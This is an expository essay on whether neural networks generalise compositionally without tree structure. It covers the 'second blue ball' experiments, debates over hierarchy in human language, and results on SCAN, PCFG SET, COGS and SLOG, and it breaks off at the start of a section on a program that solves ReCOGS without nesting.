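# Testing compositional generalisation in neural networks without assuming hierarchical structure

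## What would make a composed representation hierarchical or flat?

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, someone who understands "a cat with a dog" and "a bird with a hat" also understands "a bird with a dog" on first hearing it. Linguists and psychologists have long studied this ability in people, and machine-learning researchers now test for it in neural networks. Many of these tests, and many methods for examining the inside of a network, assume that parts combine in a tree, in which words form phrases, phrases form larger phrases, and so on up to the whole sentence. This assumption may be correct, but there are competing hypotheses.

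Languages did not have to be compositional in the familiar way. *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing* (2025) gives imaginary alternatives for describing a picture of a cat with a dog. In one, "gol" refers to the two animals' heads and "nar" to their bodies. In another, a single unanalysable word covers the entire scene, so knowing it does not help a speaker describe a bird and a dog.

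Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the design behind nearly all current large language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, every token's vector takes in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a small network transforms the result. A token's vector after a given layer is called an activation. This design allows a tree structure but doesn't build one in, so if a transformer groups "blue" with "ball", its activations must encode that grouping.

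### Second blue ball

The phrase "second blue ball" has two readings. On one, "blue ball" forms a unit and "second" applies to that unit, so the phrase means the second among the blue balls. On the other, "second" and "blue" each describe the ball separately, and the phrase means the ball that is both blue and second in the row. The smallest row that separates them comes from MPI TalkLing's *How do people process the structure of language?*, an interview with the psycholinguist Cas Coopmans:

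| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | green | blue | blue |

The flat reading picks ball 2. The hierarchical reading picks ball 3. In logical notation the difference comes down to one condition on the balls that one counts:

- Hierarchical: x is a ball, x is blue, and exactly one *blue ball* comes before x.
- Flat: x is a ball, x is blue, and exactly one *ball* comes before x.

Coopmans, de Hoop and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchy in language interpretation*, tested 20 adult speakers of Dutch, in which the phrase has the same word order as in English. On each of 192 trials, participants saw eight blue and green balls and an instruction to click on one of them. The two readings picked out different balls in half the trials and the same ball in the other half, where the colour word was superfluous. The researchers included the superfluous cases so that participants would not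 infer from the word "blue" that the speaker couldn't mean plain position. On the trials that separated the readings, 99.8% of the correct answers were hierarchical, and only three answers in the whole experiment were flat.

Participants could still have attached "second" to "blue" and looked for the second blue thing, because in a row of only balls this is always the second blue ball as well. So the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 new people and mixed triangles into the rows. If a blue triangle comes first, the next blue ball is the second blue thing but only the first blue ball. Again, 99.8% of correct answers went to the second blue ball.

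Older studies of children, which Coopmans and colleagues review, gave less consistent results. In 1982 Matthei found that five-year-olds pointed to the ball that was blue and in second position. Hamburger and Crain argued in 1984 that the task had overloaded the children, and found that four-year-olds did treat "blue ball" as a unit in an easier version.

Coopmans and colleagues then ran a version of the first experiment on a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a pre-transformer design that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a running state forward. The network received the three words and a coding of the picture, and it output either the target's position or a signal that the target was absent. When only the hierarchical reading fitted the training examples, the network got 97 to 100% of the target-present trials right after about 700 examples. When both readings fitted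 the examples, it gave the flat answer on 76.2% of the target-present test trials and the hierarchical answer on none. Even when nine in ten training examples were unambiguously hierarchical, a substantial share of its answers were still flat.

The last test worked like a small version of a compositional generalisation benchmark, which holds back some combinations for testing. The researchers trained the network on the hierarchical reading of every combination of ordinal and colour except "third red ball", then tested it on that phrase. Chance was 16.7%. The network scored 13.9% when each word was an arbitrary code, and at best 23.8% when the researchers supplied word vectors that already placed "red" near "blue" and "green".

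Coopmans and colleagues infer that the network had reached its high scores without hierarchical constituent structure. This seems likely, but the failure on "third red ball" is not really evidence about nesting, because a system with a flat record of ordinal, colour and shape would have passed that test easily. The network lacked a uniform way of treating colour words, which a system can lack with or without trees. It was also very small, with 100 hidden units, and was trained on only a few hundred artificial examples, so we can infer little from the result about a transformer trained on a large part of the internet. Coopmans and colleagues acknowledge that more natural training data could have changed the outcome.

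### The candidate structures

"Flat" covers several different things. Here is the same phrase in five forms.

| Structure | "Second blue ball" | What it can distinguish | What it cannot distinguish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unordered set | {second, blue, ball} | Which words are present | "Dog bites man" from "man bites dog"; one occurrence of a word from two |
| Numbered sequence | 1 = second, 2 = blue, 3 = ball | Order and repetition | Two groupings of the same string |
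| Unnested chunks | (second) (blue ball) | Which neighbours belong together | Groupings inside a chunk, or of chunks into larger units |
| Labelled slots | ordinal = second, colour = blue, shape = ball | Who does what, whatever the word order | Two fillers that compete for one slot |
| Nested tree | [second [blue ball]] | Groupings at any depth | Word order, unless something else records it |

With only three words, chunks and trees are nearly the same. The chunking (second) (blue ball) already marks "blue ball" as a unit and omits only the larger unit that contains both chunks. Chunks and trees differ more in longer phrases. For example, chunking "second small blue ball" as (second) (small blue ball) does not specify whether "blue ball" is a unit inside the second chunk.

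Labelled slots are hard to classify as hierarchical or flat. Suppose a system stores the three slots in the table and always answers by first discarding everything of the wrong colour or shape and then counting. It will choose the second among the blue balls every time in both Dutch experiments, even though its stored record contains no nesting. Coopmans and colleagues hold that the hierarchical reading can only come from a nested structure. One could fairly defend this by saying that the nesting is in the order of the procedure's steps. But then the nesting is the same for every phrase, and searching the stored record for a tree would not reveal one.

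A flat reading doesn't show that the underlying representation is flat, either. As Coopmans and colleagues point out, the reading could come from a tree, such as one that first joins "second" and "blue" as a pair of conditions and then adds "ball". An answer is therefore some evidence about the structure behind it, but not enough to identify that structure.

A record with one slot each for ordinal, colour and shape cannot represent "the second blue ball behind the third green triangle", which has two of each. One could add more slots, up to some limit, or let a slot hold another complete record, which would make the representation a tree.

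Uddén, Martins and colleagues (2019) define sequences and trees as graphs in *Hierarchical Structure in Sequence Processing*. Both have arrows from parent to child nodes, no loops, and a single root from which all other nodes descend. The graph is a sequence if no node has more than one child, and a tree if at least one node has more than one child and every node except the root has exactly one parent. By this definition, a root with three words attached directly to it is a hierarchy, even though no words are grouped into a smaller unit. The dispute over "second blue ball" concerns a stronger kind of hierarchy, in which one unit contains another. Trees also cannot represent the fact that Mary is the subject of both verbs in "Mary pretends not to hear", because she would need two parents and a tree does not allow that.

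Sequences and trees are hard to tell apart from speech alone because speech comes out one word at a time either way. A natural test is whether two words behave as if they were close in the tree or close in the string, which requires a sentence where the two distances differ. In a tree that branches only to the right, such as [second [blue ball]], they rise together. Uddén and colleagues give a clearer case, "the boy who fed the dog chased the girl", where "dog" is next to "chased" but the boy did the chasing.

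Whether a structure is hierarchical is a separate question from whether it is fixed. A system could use the same three slots for every input, which would be flat and fixed. Or it could build a tree when asked to point at the second blue ball and keep only a numbered sequence when asked to say the phrase backwards. In a transformer, the structure might also change from one layer to the next. Finding a tree or a flat list on one task at one layer therefore doesn't show how the network represents phrases in general.

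### The usual definition already contains a tree

The standard formal account of compositionality, which goes back to the logician Richard Montague's work around 1970, treats meaning as a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves the way things combine. Write m(s) for the meaning of an expression s. In the simplest version, where every expression has two parts,

m(s) = φ(m(left part), m(right part))

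where φ is a function that combines two meanings into one. (Fuller versions have a separate φ for each rule of grammar.) In research on networks, m(s) is usually the vector that the network computes for s, and the question is whether some reasonably simple φ makes the equation true.

To apply the equation to "second blue ball" one has to know what the left part and the right part are. There are two options:

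- [second [blue ball]] gives φ(m(second), φ(m(blue), m(ball))).
- [[second blue] ball] gives φ(φ(m(second), m(blue)), m(ball)).

The equation does not determine whether the structure is hierarchical or flat, so somebody has to supply the bracketing before the test can measure how well the vectors fit it. A poor fit could mean that the network does not compose, or that it composes according to a different structure.

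A good fit can also mislead. If φ is vector addition, both options reduce to m(second) + m(blue) + m(ball), as does every reordering of the words. The equation then holds exactly under any tree, even though the representation is an unordered collection. If φ concatenates its inputs instead, the result preserves word order but still loses the bracketing. Bracketing makes no difference whenever φ is associative, meaning φ(φ(a, b), c) = φ(a, φ(b, c)). Showing that a network represents a tree therefore requires a non-associative φ, and the correct bracketing must fit better than the wrong ones.

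### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used constituent structure to challenge neural networks. Their best-known argument concerns systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by saying that thoughts have parts, that the same parts recur in different thoughts, and that mental processes are sensitive to how the parts are arranged. A network that associates one unit with each whole thought has no such parts, so it could represent the first thought without being able to represent the second.

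Fodor and Pylyshyn did not deny that a network could be trained to have both abilities. They objected that nothing about such a network makes the abilities go together, so systematicity, a general fact about minds, would be a lucky result of training. They would have called a network designed so that the abilities had to go together an implementation of the classical symbol system rather than an alternative to it. Later researchers met the challenge in several ways, such as with tensor product representations, which use a vector to store each element together with its position.

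The argument is a good one for reusable parts, but a weaker one for trees in particular. Two labelled slots, one for the lover and one for the loved, are enough to represent "John loves the girl". The case for nesting comes from sentences like "Mary thinks that John loves the girl", where a whole thought fills a slot in another, and from the fact, which Fodor and Pylyshyn also stressed, that there seems to be no principled limit to how many times thoughts can be nested this way.

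### Is human language hierarchical?

Linguists draw trees for sentences partly because whole groups of words can behave like single words. *Syntax* (2014) gives the example of "she" and "David and Anson's sleepy cat", which can replace each other in a wide range of sentences. Such facts are about how to describe a language, and it is a further claim that people build the same trees in their heads as they talk.

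Frank, Bod and Christiansen (2012), in *How hierarchical is language use?*, deny that the step is safe. They accept that nested brackets are useful for analysing a sentence. For *using* one, they propose something closer to this:

[Sentences] [can be analysed] [as hierarchically structured]

In a flat representation, the chunks have an order but no further part-whole structure. One argument for this view is that it is simpler. Another is evolutionary: other animals handle sequences, so a language faculty built on sequence processing would not have required a special evolutionary step. There is also a range of experimental evidence. Speakers make agreement errors such as "The coat with the ripped cuffs by the orange balls were", and the error rate depends on the distance between words in the string, not in the tree. Recurrent networks with no built-in hierarchy also predicted people's reading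 times better than models with explicit phrase structure did.

Another of their examples is less convincing. People read "tossed" more slowly than "thrown" in "The coach smiled at the player tossed a frisbee", supposedly because they briefly take "the player tossed" as a coherent phrase. But "tossed", unlike "thrown", can be a past tense as well as a participle, and that ambiguity alone may slow readers down.

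Frank and colleagues suggest that speakers combine chunks by running several sequences in parallel and switching between them. For example, "Put your knife and fork down" combines "put X down", "your X" and "knife and fork". In *How hierarchical is language use?*, Florian, a contributor to the linguistics mailing list Funknet, objected that this just restates the claim that language is hierarchical. The objection has some force, because the speaker must keep "put X down" open while another sequence fills its gap, then return to "down" after "fork", which looks a lot like nesting. The real difference may be in how deep the embedding can go. Frank and colleagues expect parallel sequences to interfere with one another more as their number grows, which would soon limit embedding, whereas the grammars of theoretical linguistics set no limit.

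Priming, in which people process a pattern faster when they have just met it, provides newer evidence for flat representations. Many psychologists had taken priming between sentences as a sign that people represent constituents. Nielsen and Christiansen (2023), in *Does he hears a prime I prefer the?*, tested whether priming also occurs between word sequences that are not constituents. Forty students judged whether each of 320 three-word strings could be part of an English sentence. A string such as "of the best" sometimes followed one with the same sequence of word classes, such as "in a short", and sometimes one with a different sequence, such as "and I must". The students responded 32 milliseconds faster on average after a matching string (849 versus 881 milliseconds).

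The gain was 31 milliseconds in a second experiment, with 57 students at another university, although the 95% interval just includes zero. That experiment also included primes with the same word classes in reverse order. The gain was 58 milliseconds relative to those primes, and the interval excluded zero, so the order of the classes matters as well as their presence. In transcripts of telephone calls, speakers reused such sequences from the previous turn more than expected by chance, even after the researchers discounted word-for-word repetition and any overlap that constituents could explain.

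*Evidence for the representation of non-hierarchical structures in language*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in January 2026, presents the two authors' fuller case. According to SciTechDaily's *Have We Been Wrong About Language for 70 Years?* (2026), it draws on experiments, an eye-tracking study and telephone conversations, and again finds priming for sequences that are not constituents. In the SciTechDaily article, Nielsen says that people have some knowledge of how sentences are built that the usual grammar rules leave out. Christiansen goes further and suggests that flatter structure might account for language use in general.

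Nielsen's claim fits the evidence better. Priming for "in a short" indicates that people represent something besides constituents, but it does not show that they do without constituents. Nielsen and Christiansen themselves cite an experiment by Scheepers in which priming depended on which noun a relative clause attached to, even though the word order stayed the same. Sequences of word classes cannot easily explain that result. In *Are Trees Real?*, a Because Language podcast interview about the 2026 article, Christiansen calls trees useful for description and doubts only that they are what is in the head.

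Some brain recordings support the view that comprehension is hierarchical. Brennan and Hale (2019), in *Hierarchical structure guides rapid linguistic predictions during naturalistic listening*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of people listening to an audiobook and compared it with three computational models' predictions of each upcoming word's class. Predictions based on hierarchical structure explained part of the brain signal that sequential information could not. *The neurobiology of human sequential signal prediction* (2026) reviews imaging studies in which a region of the left frontal lobe responds more strongly to sequences from grammars that allow nesting than to sequences from simpler grammars. Frank and colleagues argued, about an earlier result of this kind, that the nested grammar also made people connect non-adjacent items, which alone could account for the extra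 activity.

Burroughs, Kazanina and Houghton (2020), in *Grammatical category and the neural processing of phrases*, played 20 people steady streams of one-syllable words. When the words paired up into phrases ("cold food loud room"), brain activity showed a clear rhythm at the rate of the pairs. When adjectives and verbs alternated just as regularly without forming phrases ("rough give ill tell"), no significant rhythm appeared at that rate, although a simulation based on word statistics alone had predicted one. So the brain seems to combine words into units. But "cold food" has no phrase nested inside it, so a flat chunk would explain the rhythm as well as a tree would. The rhythm was also weaker when the phrases varied in type ("that word send less"), which would not be expected if the brain were tracking only abstract phrases. Burroughs and colleagues conclude that the brain uses both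 linear and hierarchical operations.

"Second blue ball" is therefore among the better evidence for nesting in human comprehension, but it does not quite contradict Frank and colleagues, who never excluded hierarchical operations. They expect to find them when a person is paying attention, when the task depends on the exact structure, and when context offers little help. An experiment in which people click on coloured balls fits these conditions fairly well. Coopmans and colleagues reply that this account gives people two systems, a flat one for everyday use and a hierarchical one for hard cases, and that a single hierarchical system would be simpler.

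## How is compositional generalisation tested, and how do networks score?

In most tests of compositional generalisation, researchers write a small grammar that generates inputs with their correct outputs, keep certain combinations out of the training data, and test the trained network on those combinations. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, state that in a fair test no combination in the test set may occur in training, but every basic part and every rule for combining parts must. An unknown word then cannot explain a failure. An answer normally counts only if it matches the correct output exactly, so a single wrong symbol makes even a long output count as wrong.

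People can assume hierarchical structure when they write the grammar that generates a test's data, when they choose which examples to withhold from training, or only when they interpret the score.

### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without systematicity*, introduced SCAN, in which a network translates commands into actions:

- jump twice and turn left → JUMP JUMP LTURN

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM from the Dutch study. The networks got almost everything right when the two researchers split the commands randomly between training and test. They did very badly when the test required longer action sequences than any in training, or when training included "jump" only by itself. As *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) explains, the network had seen "walk", "run" and "look"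 in all sorts of commands, and it needed to treat "jump" the same way.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) replied that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. In *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula and colleagues (2018) had already withheld phrases such as "jump around right" from training, while including each of their words in other commands. Their networks generalised considerably more than in the original tests, but still not systematically.

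SCAN's grammar groups "jump twice" and "turn left" into phrases, but Lake and Baroni withheld items from training by word or by length, and neither criterion depends on that grouping. The failure on "jump" resembles the LSTM's failure on "third red ball", which a flat system with labelled slots could have avoided. A low score on the "jump" split is therefore little evidence about whether a network uses tree structure, unless one assumes that trees are the only way to generalise.

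### PCFG SET

Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, thought that compositionality had too many sides for a single score, so they ran five tests on one artificial language. They called it PCFG SET, after the probabilistic context-free grammar that generates it. Each input is an instruction for editing strings:

- append swap F G H , repeat I J → H G F I J I J

Here "swap" exchanges the first and last letters of F G H, "repeat" doubles I J, and "append" joins the results. The grammar has rules of the form S → function S, where S is a string or another complete instruction, so instructions can be nested to any depth. Hupkes and colleagues adjusted the rule probabilities until the depths of the instructions' parse trees matched those of English sentences.

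Their transformer got 92% of ordinary test items right. In the five tests it did as follows:

| Test | What the researchers did | What the test isolates | Transformer's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | Withheld four pairs of adjacent functions, such as "swap repeat" | Recombining familiar parts | 72% correct |
| Productivity | Trained on up to eight functions per input, tested on nine or more | Going beyond the training length | 50% correct |
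| Substitutivity | Gave four functions a synonym | Treating synonyms alike | Same output for 98% of inputs with common synonyms, 90% with synonyms seen only in one-function inputs |
| Localism | Made the network solve the innermost instruction first, then work outwards | Building a whole from its immediate parts | Same output as in one go for 54% of inputs |
| Overgeneralisation | Gave four function pairs irregular meanings in a few training examples | Preferring a rule to memorised exceptions | Regular answer for 88% of exceptions at the peak |

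In the substitutivity and localism tests, Hupkes and colleagues compared the network's outputs with each other, so a consistent mistake counted as a success. The 90% match rate in the harder synonym test includes pairs that matched because both outputs were correct. Among pairs with at least one wrong output, only 34% matched.

In the localism test, the researchers impose the tree on the network by making it solve the input one operation at a time. Given "echo append C , prepend B , A", the network first solves "prepend B , A", which gives A B. It then solves "append C , A B", which gives C A B, and finally "echo C A B", which repeats the last letter to give C A B B. If the network works through the whole input in the same order internally, it should give the same answer either way.

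Hupkes and colleagues suspect that the networks fuse neighbouring functions, so that "reverse echo" becomes one operation on a string, bracketed as [[reverse echo] A B C] instead of [reverse [echo A B C]]. Both bracketings give the correct answer because applying functions in sequence is associative, so ordinary accuracy cannot distinguish them. A low localism score could therefore come from a network that composes perfectly well, but according to a different tree.

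The length of the strings could also be the cause. The researchers examined 300 failures by hand and found that, in the most common kind, solving the instruction in steps had produced a string of more than five letters, longer than any string argument in training. For example, a network might solve "reverse echo A B C D E" but not "reverse A B C D E E", although the answer is the same. This suggests the network had not learned a fully general "reverse", but it is weak evidence about the order in which the network combines the parts of an instruction.

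### COGS

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, used a fragment of English. The network has to translate a sentence into a logical form:

- A hedgehog ate the cake → `*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)`

The numbers are word positions, counted from zero, and the asterisk marks "the". The agent is the eater, and the theme is the thing eaten.

The test set has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 cases. In 18 of them a familiar word appears in a familiar kind of sentence where training never put it. For example, the network sees "hedgehog" only as a subject and must interpret "The baby liked the hedgehog". *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes this as learning to fill fixed templates. The other three cases test structural generalisation:

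- Training has modifiers only on objects ("Noah ate the cake on the plate"), and the test puts them on subjects ("The cake on the table burned").
- Training nests clauses up to two deep ("Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced"), and the test nests them three to twelve deep.
- The test does the same with modifiers, as in "the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor".

Kim and Linzen trained a small transformer from scratch. It scored 96% on an ordinary test set and 35% on the new combinations. Its accuracy on the 18 lexical cases averaged about 41%, ranging from zero for names it had seen only in isolation to 99% for turning active verbs passive. It scored zero on all three structural cases. With 100 training examples of each key word instead of one, the overall score rose to 63%, but the structural scores stayed at zero. A transformer with about five times as many parameters did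 no better.

The two nesting cases also require longer outputs, and length alone can cause errors. Across all the networks Kim and Linzen tested, 90% of the errors on these cases came from ending the output too early. The transformer also got only 13% of the longest outputs right in the ordinary test set, where the structures were familiar. The subject-modifier case is less confounded by length, though it is perhaps harsher than what children face. In a sample of speech to children, Kim and Linzen found 13 subjects and over 100 objects with such modifiers, whereas COGS training has none on subjects. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) showed that incidental details of the logical forms also strongly affect the scores.

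The grammar that generates COGS gives each sentence a tree structure. This structure also determines which examples are withheld from training, since the structural test cases are new arrangements of phrases. A system does not need to contain the same trees to solve COGS. Kim and Linzen acknowledge that a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states and no separate memory for nesting, can process the recursive structures in the dataset.

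### Which COGS cases do the training data support?

A network's failure counts against it only if the training data support the right answer. *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (Maeda, Seiller and Oseki, 2026) examined whether they do in all 21 cases, without training a network.

They give each word an address, its path through the logical form. In "Noah ate the cake on the plate", the address of "cake" is theme, and the address of "plate" is theme.nmod_on, meaning a modifier introduced by "on" and attached to the theme. The addresses that a sentence uses form its template. Maeda and colleagues then merge addresses that they decide to treat as alike, and a word seen at one address becomes admissible at every address merged with it. The words admissible at address a are

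S⁺(a) = the union of R(a′) over all a′ with σ(a′) = σ(a)

where R(a′) is the set of words seen at a′ in training and σ is the merging. (In category theory this is an example of a left Kan extension.) The data license a test sentence if its merged template occurs in training and each of its words is admissible at its address.

The mergings in this table are cumulative from top to bottom. The last column gives Kim and Linzen's transformer scores.

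| Cases in COGS | Merging that licenses most of them | Licensed | Transformer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb in a new frame, such as active to passive (6) | None | 88–90% | 38–99% |
| More deeply nested clauses (1) | Keep only the last label of each address | 99.8% | 0% |
| Noun in a new role (7) | Also merge agent, theme and recipient | 99.8–100% | 30–87% |
| Modifier on the subject (1) | Same as for nouns in new roles | 92% | 0% |
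| Word seen only in isolation (5) | Also merge words of the same class | 100% | 0–17% |
| More deeply nested modifiers (1) | None of these | 22% | 0% |

The data license 26% of the test sentences without any merging and 96% with all of these mergings. Some of the transformer's failures can't be due to missing data. After seeing "The glass shattered", it got only 38% of sentences like "Liam shattered the jigsaw" right, although the data license almost nine in ten of them without any merging. By contrast, to use "shark" in a sentence after seeing it only by itself, a learner has to infer that it behaves like other nouns.

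Merging slots that share a last label lets a learner accept deeper clauses, but it discards the path to each slot. The theme of a deeply embedded verb is then treated the same as the theme of the main verb, and the template becomes a flat collection of labelled slots. Because these slots do not record which theme belongs to which verb, the learner could accept a sentence and still write the wrong logical form.

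Maeda and colleagues state that templates keep count of repeated labels. A sentence with twelve embedded clauses has more clause labels than any training sentence, so it should fail, yet nearly all such sentences pass. The calculation seems to ignore repetition, which would make the result for nested clauses almost automatic. For nested modifiers, merging "in", "on" and "beside", along with other distinctions, raised the licensed share from 22% to 98.5% but left only two templates in the whole training set. Maeda and colleagues consider this too coarse to be a reasonable generalisation.

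### How do pretrained models score?

Specialised methods now reach near-perfect accuracy on SCAN and COGS. According to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality ?* (2025), they do so with extra training examples or with drastic changes to the architecture that nobody has shown to work at scale beyond these benchmarks.

Fu and Liu tested two general language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, both released in 2024. They first trained each model to imitate the benchmark's correct outputs, then added reinforcement learning, in which the model produces complete answers and receives a reward for good ones. The table gives accuracy before and after reinforcement learning, using the better of two reward schemes. In GeoQuery and CFQ, the model has to turn questions into database queries.

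| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer outputs | 12% → 23% | 18% → 23% |
| SCAN, new combinations with "turn left" | 69% → 72% | 78% → 79% |
| COGS | 81% → 84% | 82% → 83% |
| GeoQuery, new query templates | 50% → 52% | 74% → 78% |
| CFQ, average of three splits | 81% → 84% | 79% → 81% |

The COGS scores are much higher than 35%, but only three of the 21 cases are structural, so a model could fail all three completely and still score 86%.

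SLOG, a 2023 successor to COGS, has 17 structural categories, and its training data contain no relative clauses and no questions with "who" or "what". *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) cites the original results of about 40% for two pretrained models, T5 and LLaMA, and 27% for a transformer trained from scratch. LLaMA parsed 99% of sentences correctly when modifiers were nested three deep, but only 21% when they were nested five to twelve deep. It scored zero when clauses were embedded five to twelve deep in the middle of other clauses. AM-Parser, a hybrid system in which a network labels the words and hand-written rules combine them, scored between 99% and 100% on all of these deep sentences and 71% overall. Built-in rules for nesting clearly help with depth, but AM-Parser scored zero on two categories that its rules could not express.

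Wei's own system learns its combination rules and reaches 67%, but it doesn't discover the tree by itself, because its training targets are the steps of a parser that uses 24 grammatical categories chosen by Wei. The system scored 41.4% on questions containing modified nouns. When Wei used a different grammatical scheme to divide these questions into ten subtypes, the system got every question right in six subtypes and none right in the other four. Whether a score looks like partial success can therefore depend on which grammar defines the categories.

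Stronger models have also struggled with new combinations. In *COGITAO* (2025), which tests models on transforming coloured grids, Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's o3 did reasonably well on familiar combinations of transformations but far worse on new ones. All the models mentioned here are weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so these scores do not show the current limit.

Pretraining also changes what the scores mean. The COGS training set never uses "hedgehog" as an object, so that use is new to a network trained from scratch. A model pretrained on a large part of the internet has already been trained on sentences about people feeding hedgehogs, and certainly on subjects with modifiers. The main new thing for it is the notation for the answer. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* that outsiders largely don't know what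 is in these models' training data, so they cannot tell whether a high score reflects generalisation or prior exposure. The benchmarks have been public for years and may be in the data too. In *COGITAO*, models did significantly better when the prompt called a transformation "rotate90" than when it used a code such as "t2", which suggests that they were using what they had already learned about rotation.

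### The effect of scale and training coverage

To know exactly what is new, researchers train networks from scratch on artificial tasks. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, built tasks from M modules, each task using up to K of them, so that the number of possible tasks grows roughly as M to the power K. Their main family of tasks has the form

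output = Ω · ReLU(z₁Θ₁x + z₂Θ₂x + …)

where x is the input, each Θ is a module's table of weights, each z says how strongly the task uses that module, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a final set of weights common to all tasks. The researchers mostly trained multilayer perceptrons, simple networks of fully connected layers, and tested them on withheld combinations of modules.

Networks generalised better when they were trained on more tasks, and the number of training tasks required grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Larger networks also did better, provided that they had enough data, even though they have more room to memorise. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network can approximate all the tasks with a number of neurons that grows in proportion to M, whereas memorising every task would take exponentially many. The proof does not show that training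 will find such a network.

Scale helped only if every module appeared in training and no group of modules appeared only with one another, never with the rest. Generalisation suffered when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were especially common. In networks that generalised, a linear probe could identify the active modules from the activations. Networks that failed often lost this information in their deeper layers, even when the researchers had supplied it directly in the input.

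This is good evidence that ordinary networks can generalise compositionally, but the composition is flat. The formula adds the modules together, so their order and grouping don't matter.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, studied a task that does have grouping. The network receives three tokens and must output

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

where f₁ and f₂ are random lookup tables, so there is no regularity to exploit apart from the two-step structure. Suppose that the pairs (a, b) and (c, d) give the same intermediate result. A learner can discover this if both pairs produce the same output whenever the same third token follows them. Having seen the output for (a, b, g), it can then infer the output for (c, d, g) by substitution. Chang and colleagues define the coverage of a training set as all the inputs that a learner can reach from it by chains of such substitutions.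 Their claim is that a learner relying only on this kind of pattern matching cannot reliably generalise further.

GPT-2-style transformers behaved as predicted. With 50 possible tokens, accuracy outside coverage stayed at chance, which was 2%, however long the training went on. Inside coverage, the networks learned faster when the data gave more evidence that two pairs were interchangeable. If a learner needs k pieces of evidence for each such equivalence, the number of training examples must grow at least as the number of tokens to the power

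2.5 − 0.5/k

apart from logarithmic factors. This is 2 for k = 1, hence a quadratic requirement at the minimum, and approaches 2.5 for large k. The measured exponent was 2.26. Doubling the vocabulary thus requires almost five times as much data, although the number of possible inputs grows eightfold. Increasing the network from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters left the exponent essentially unchanged.

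This doesn't necessarily conflict with Redhardt and colleagues' finding that size helps. They measured how well networks of different sizes generalise when they have enough data, whereas Chang and colleagues measured how much data networks need to generalise almost perfectly. Random lookup tables also offer fewer shortcuts than smooth functions. Chang and colleagues expect networks to generalise beyond coverage when the functions have useful properties, such as giving the same result in either order, or when the network can reuse one operation in several places.

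This approach is useful for the question of trees because one can calculate coverage without supplying a bracketing. The definition compares fragments at any subset of positions, so the data determine which tokens behave as a unit. Chang and colleagues also tried a task that no tree can describe, in which x₂ feeds into both f₁ and f₂, much as Mary is the subject of two verbs in "Mary pretends not to hear". This task was much harder for the transformers. After extremely long training on nearly all the possible combinations, one reached 96%, but its activations encoded the intermediate result separately for each value of x₂. Training the networks to write out the intermediate result helped, but did not remove the problem.

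### When is a combination really new?

Pruthi and colleagues argue that researchers have been defining new combinations too superficially, because two different sequences of functions can do the same thing. They call this composition equivalence. For example, taking the most frequent letter of "banana" and then keeping only vowels gives "a", and so does applying the two functions in the opposite order. The two orders agree on any word whose most frequent letter is a vowel, so a network trained on one can often answer correctly for the other without learning what either function does.

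The researchers tested small transformers on sequences of two to six functions. When the functions were random one-to-one lookup tables, so that no two sequences were equivalent, networks trained only on final outputs scored zero on new sequences of every length. When the researchers added a function that leaves its input unchanged, the same kind of network scored nearly perfectly, because many test sequences now differed from training sequences only in the position of that function. With functions that edit strings, accuracy rose from near zero to roughly 80% as the share of test sequences with an equivalent in training rose from none to all.

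Even partial equivalence between sequences inflated the scores. Pruthi and colleagues normally counted two sequences as equivalent if they agreed on at least 1% of random inputs. When they required 95% agreement, accuracy on the supposedly unrelated test sequences was 84%, because the higher threshold missed many weaker equivalences.

The zero scores come from a demanding test. The networks were trained only on complete sequences, never on a single lookup table by itself, whereas SCAN's training data at least includes "jump" alone. Networks that learned to write out every intermediate result did almost perfectly on new sequences of the training length. But these networks also did worse as module coverage declined, meaning that functions appeared at positions or next to neighbours that were rare in training.

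PCFG SET contains many equivalences of this kind. The function "copy" changes nothing, and "remove_second" discards an entire argument. The systematicity test withheld the pair "repeat remove_second" from training, but it did not exclude "remove_second repeat A B , C D", which gives the same result as "repeat remove_second A B , C D". The transformer scored 80% on "repeat remove_second" and only 53% on "swap repeat", where reversing the order usually changes the result. We would expect this gap if equivalences help, although "remove_second" is also an easier function in general.

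Pruthi and colleagues found a similar effect in a pretrained model. They trained Llama3-8B to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark with several implementations of the same function. Accuracy on withheld implementations rose substantially when training included other implementations of the same function, and only slightly when it did not. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this. Real programs may resemble one another in other ways, so equivalence may not fully explain the effect. The controlled experiments used only functions applied one after another, and Pruthi and colleagues leave open how far the results extend to nested compositions.

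## Can a network pass these tests without building a tree?

The grammar behind COGS nests phrases inside phrases, and Kim and Linzen's transformer scored zero on the three cases that rearrange them. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (Bruns, 2025) presents a program that gets nearly all of these sentences right in ReCOGS, a revised form of COGS, without ever forming a nested phrase. A transformer could carry out each of the program's operations.

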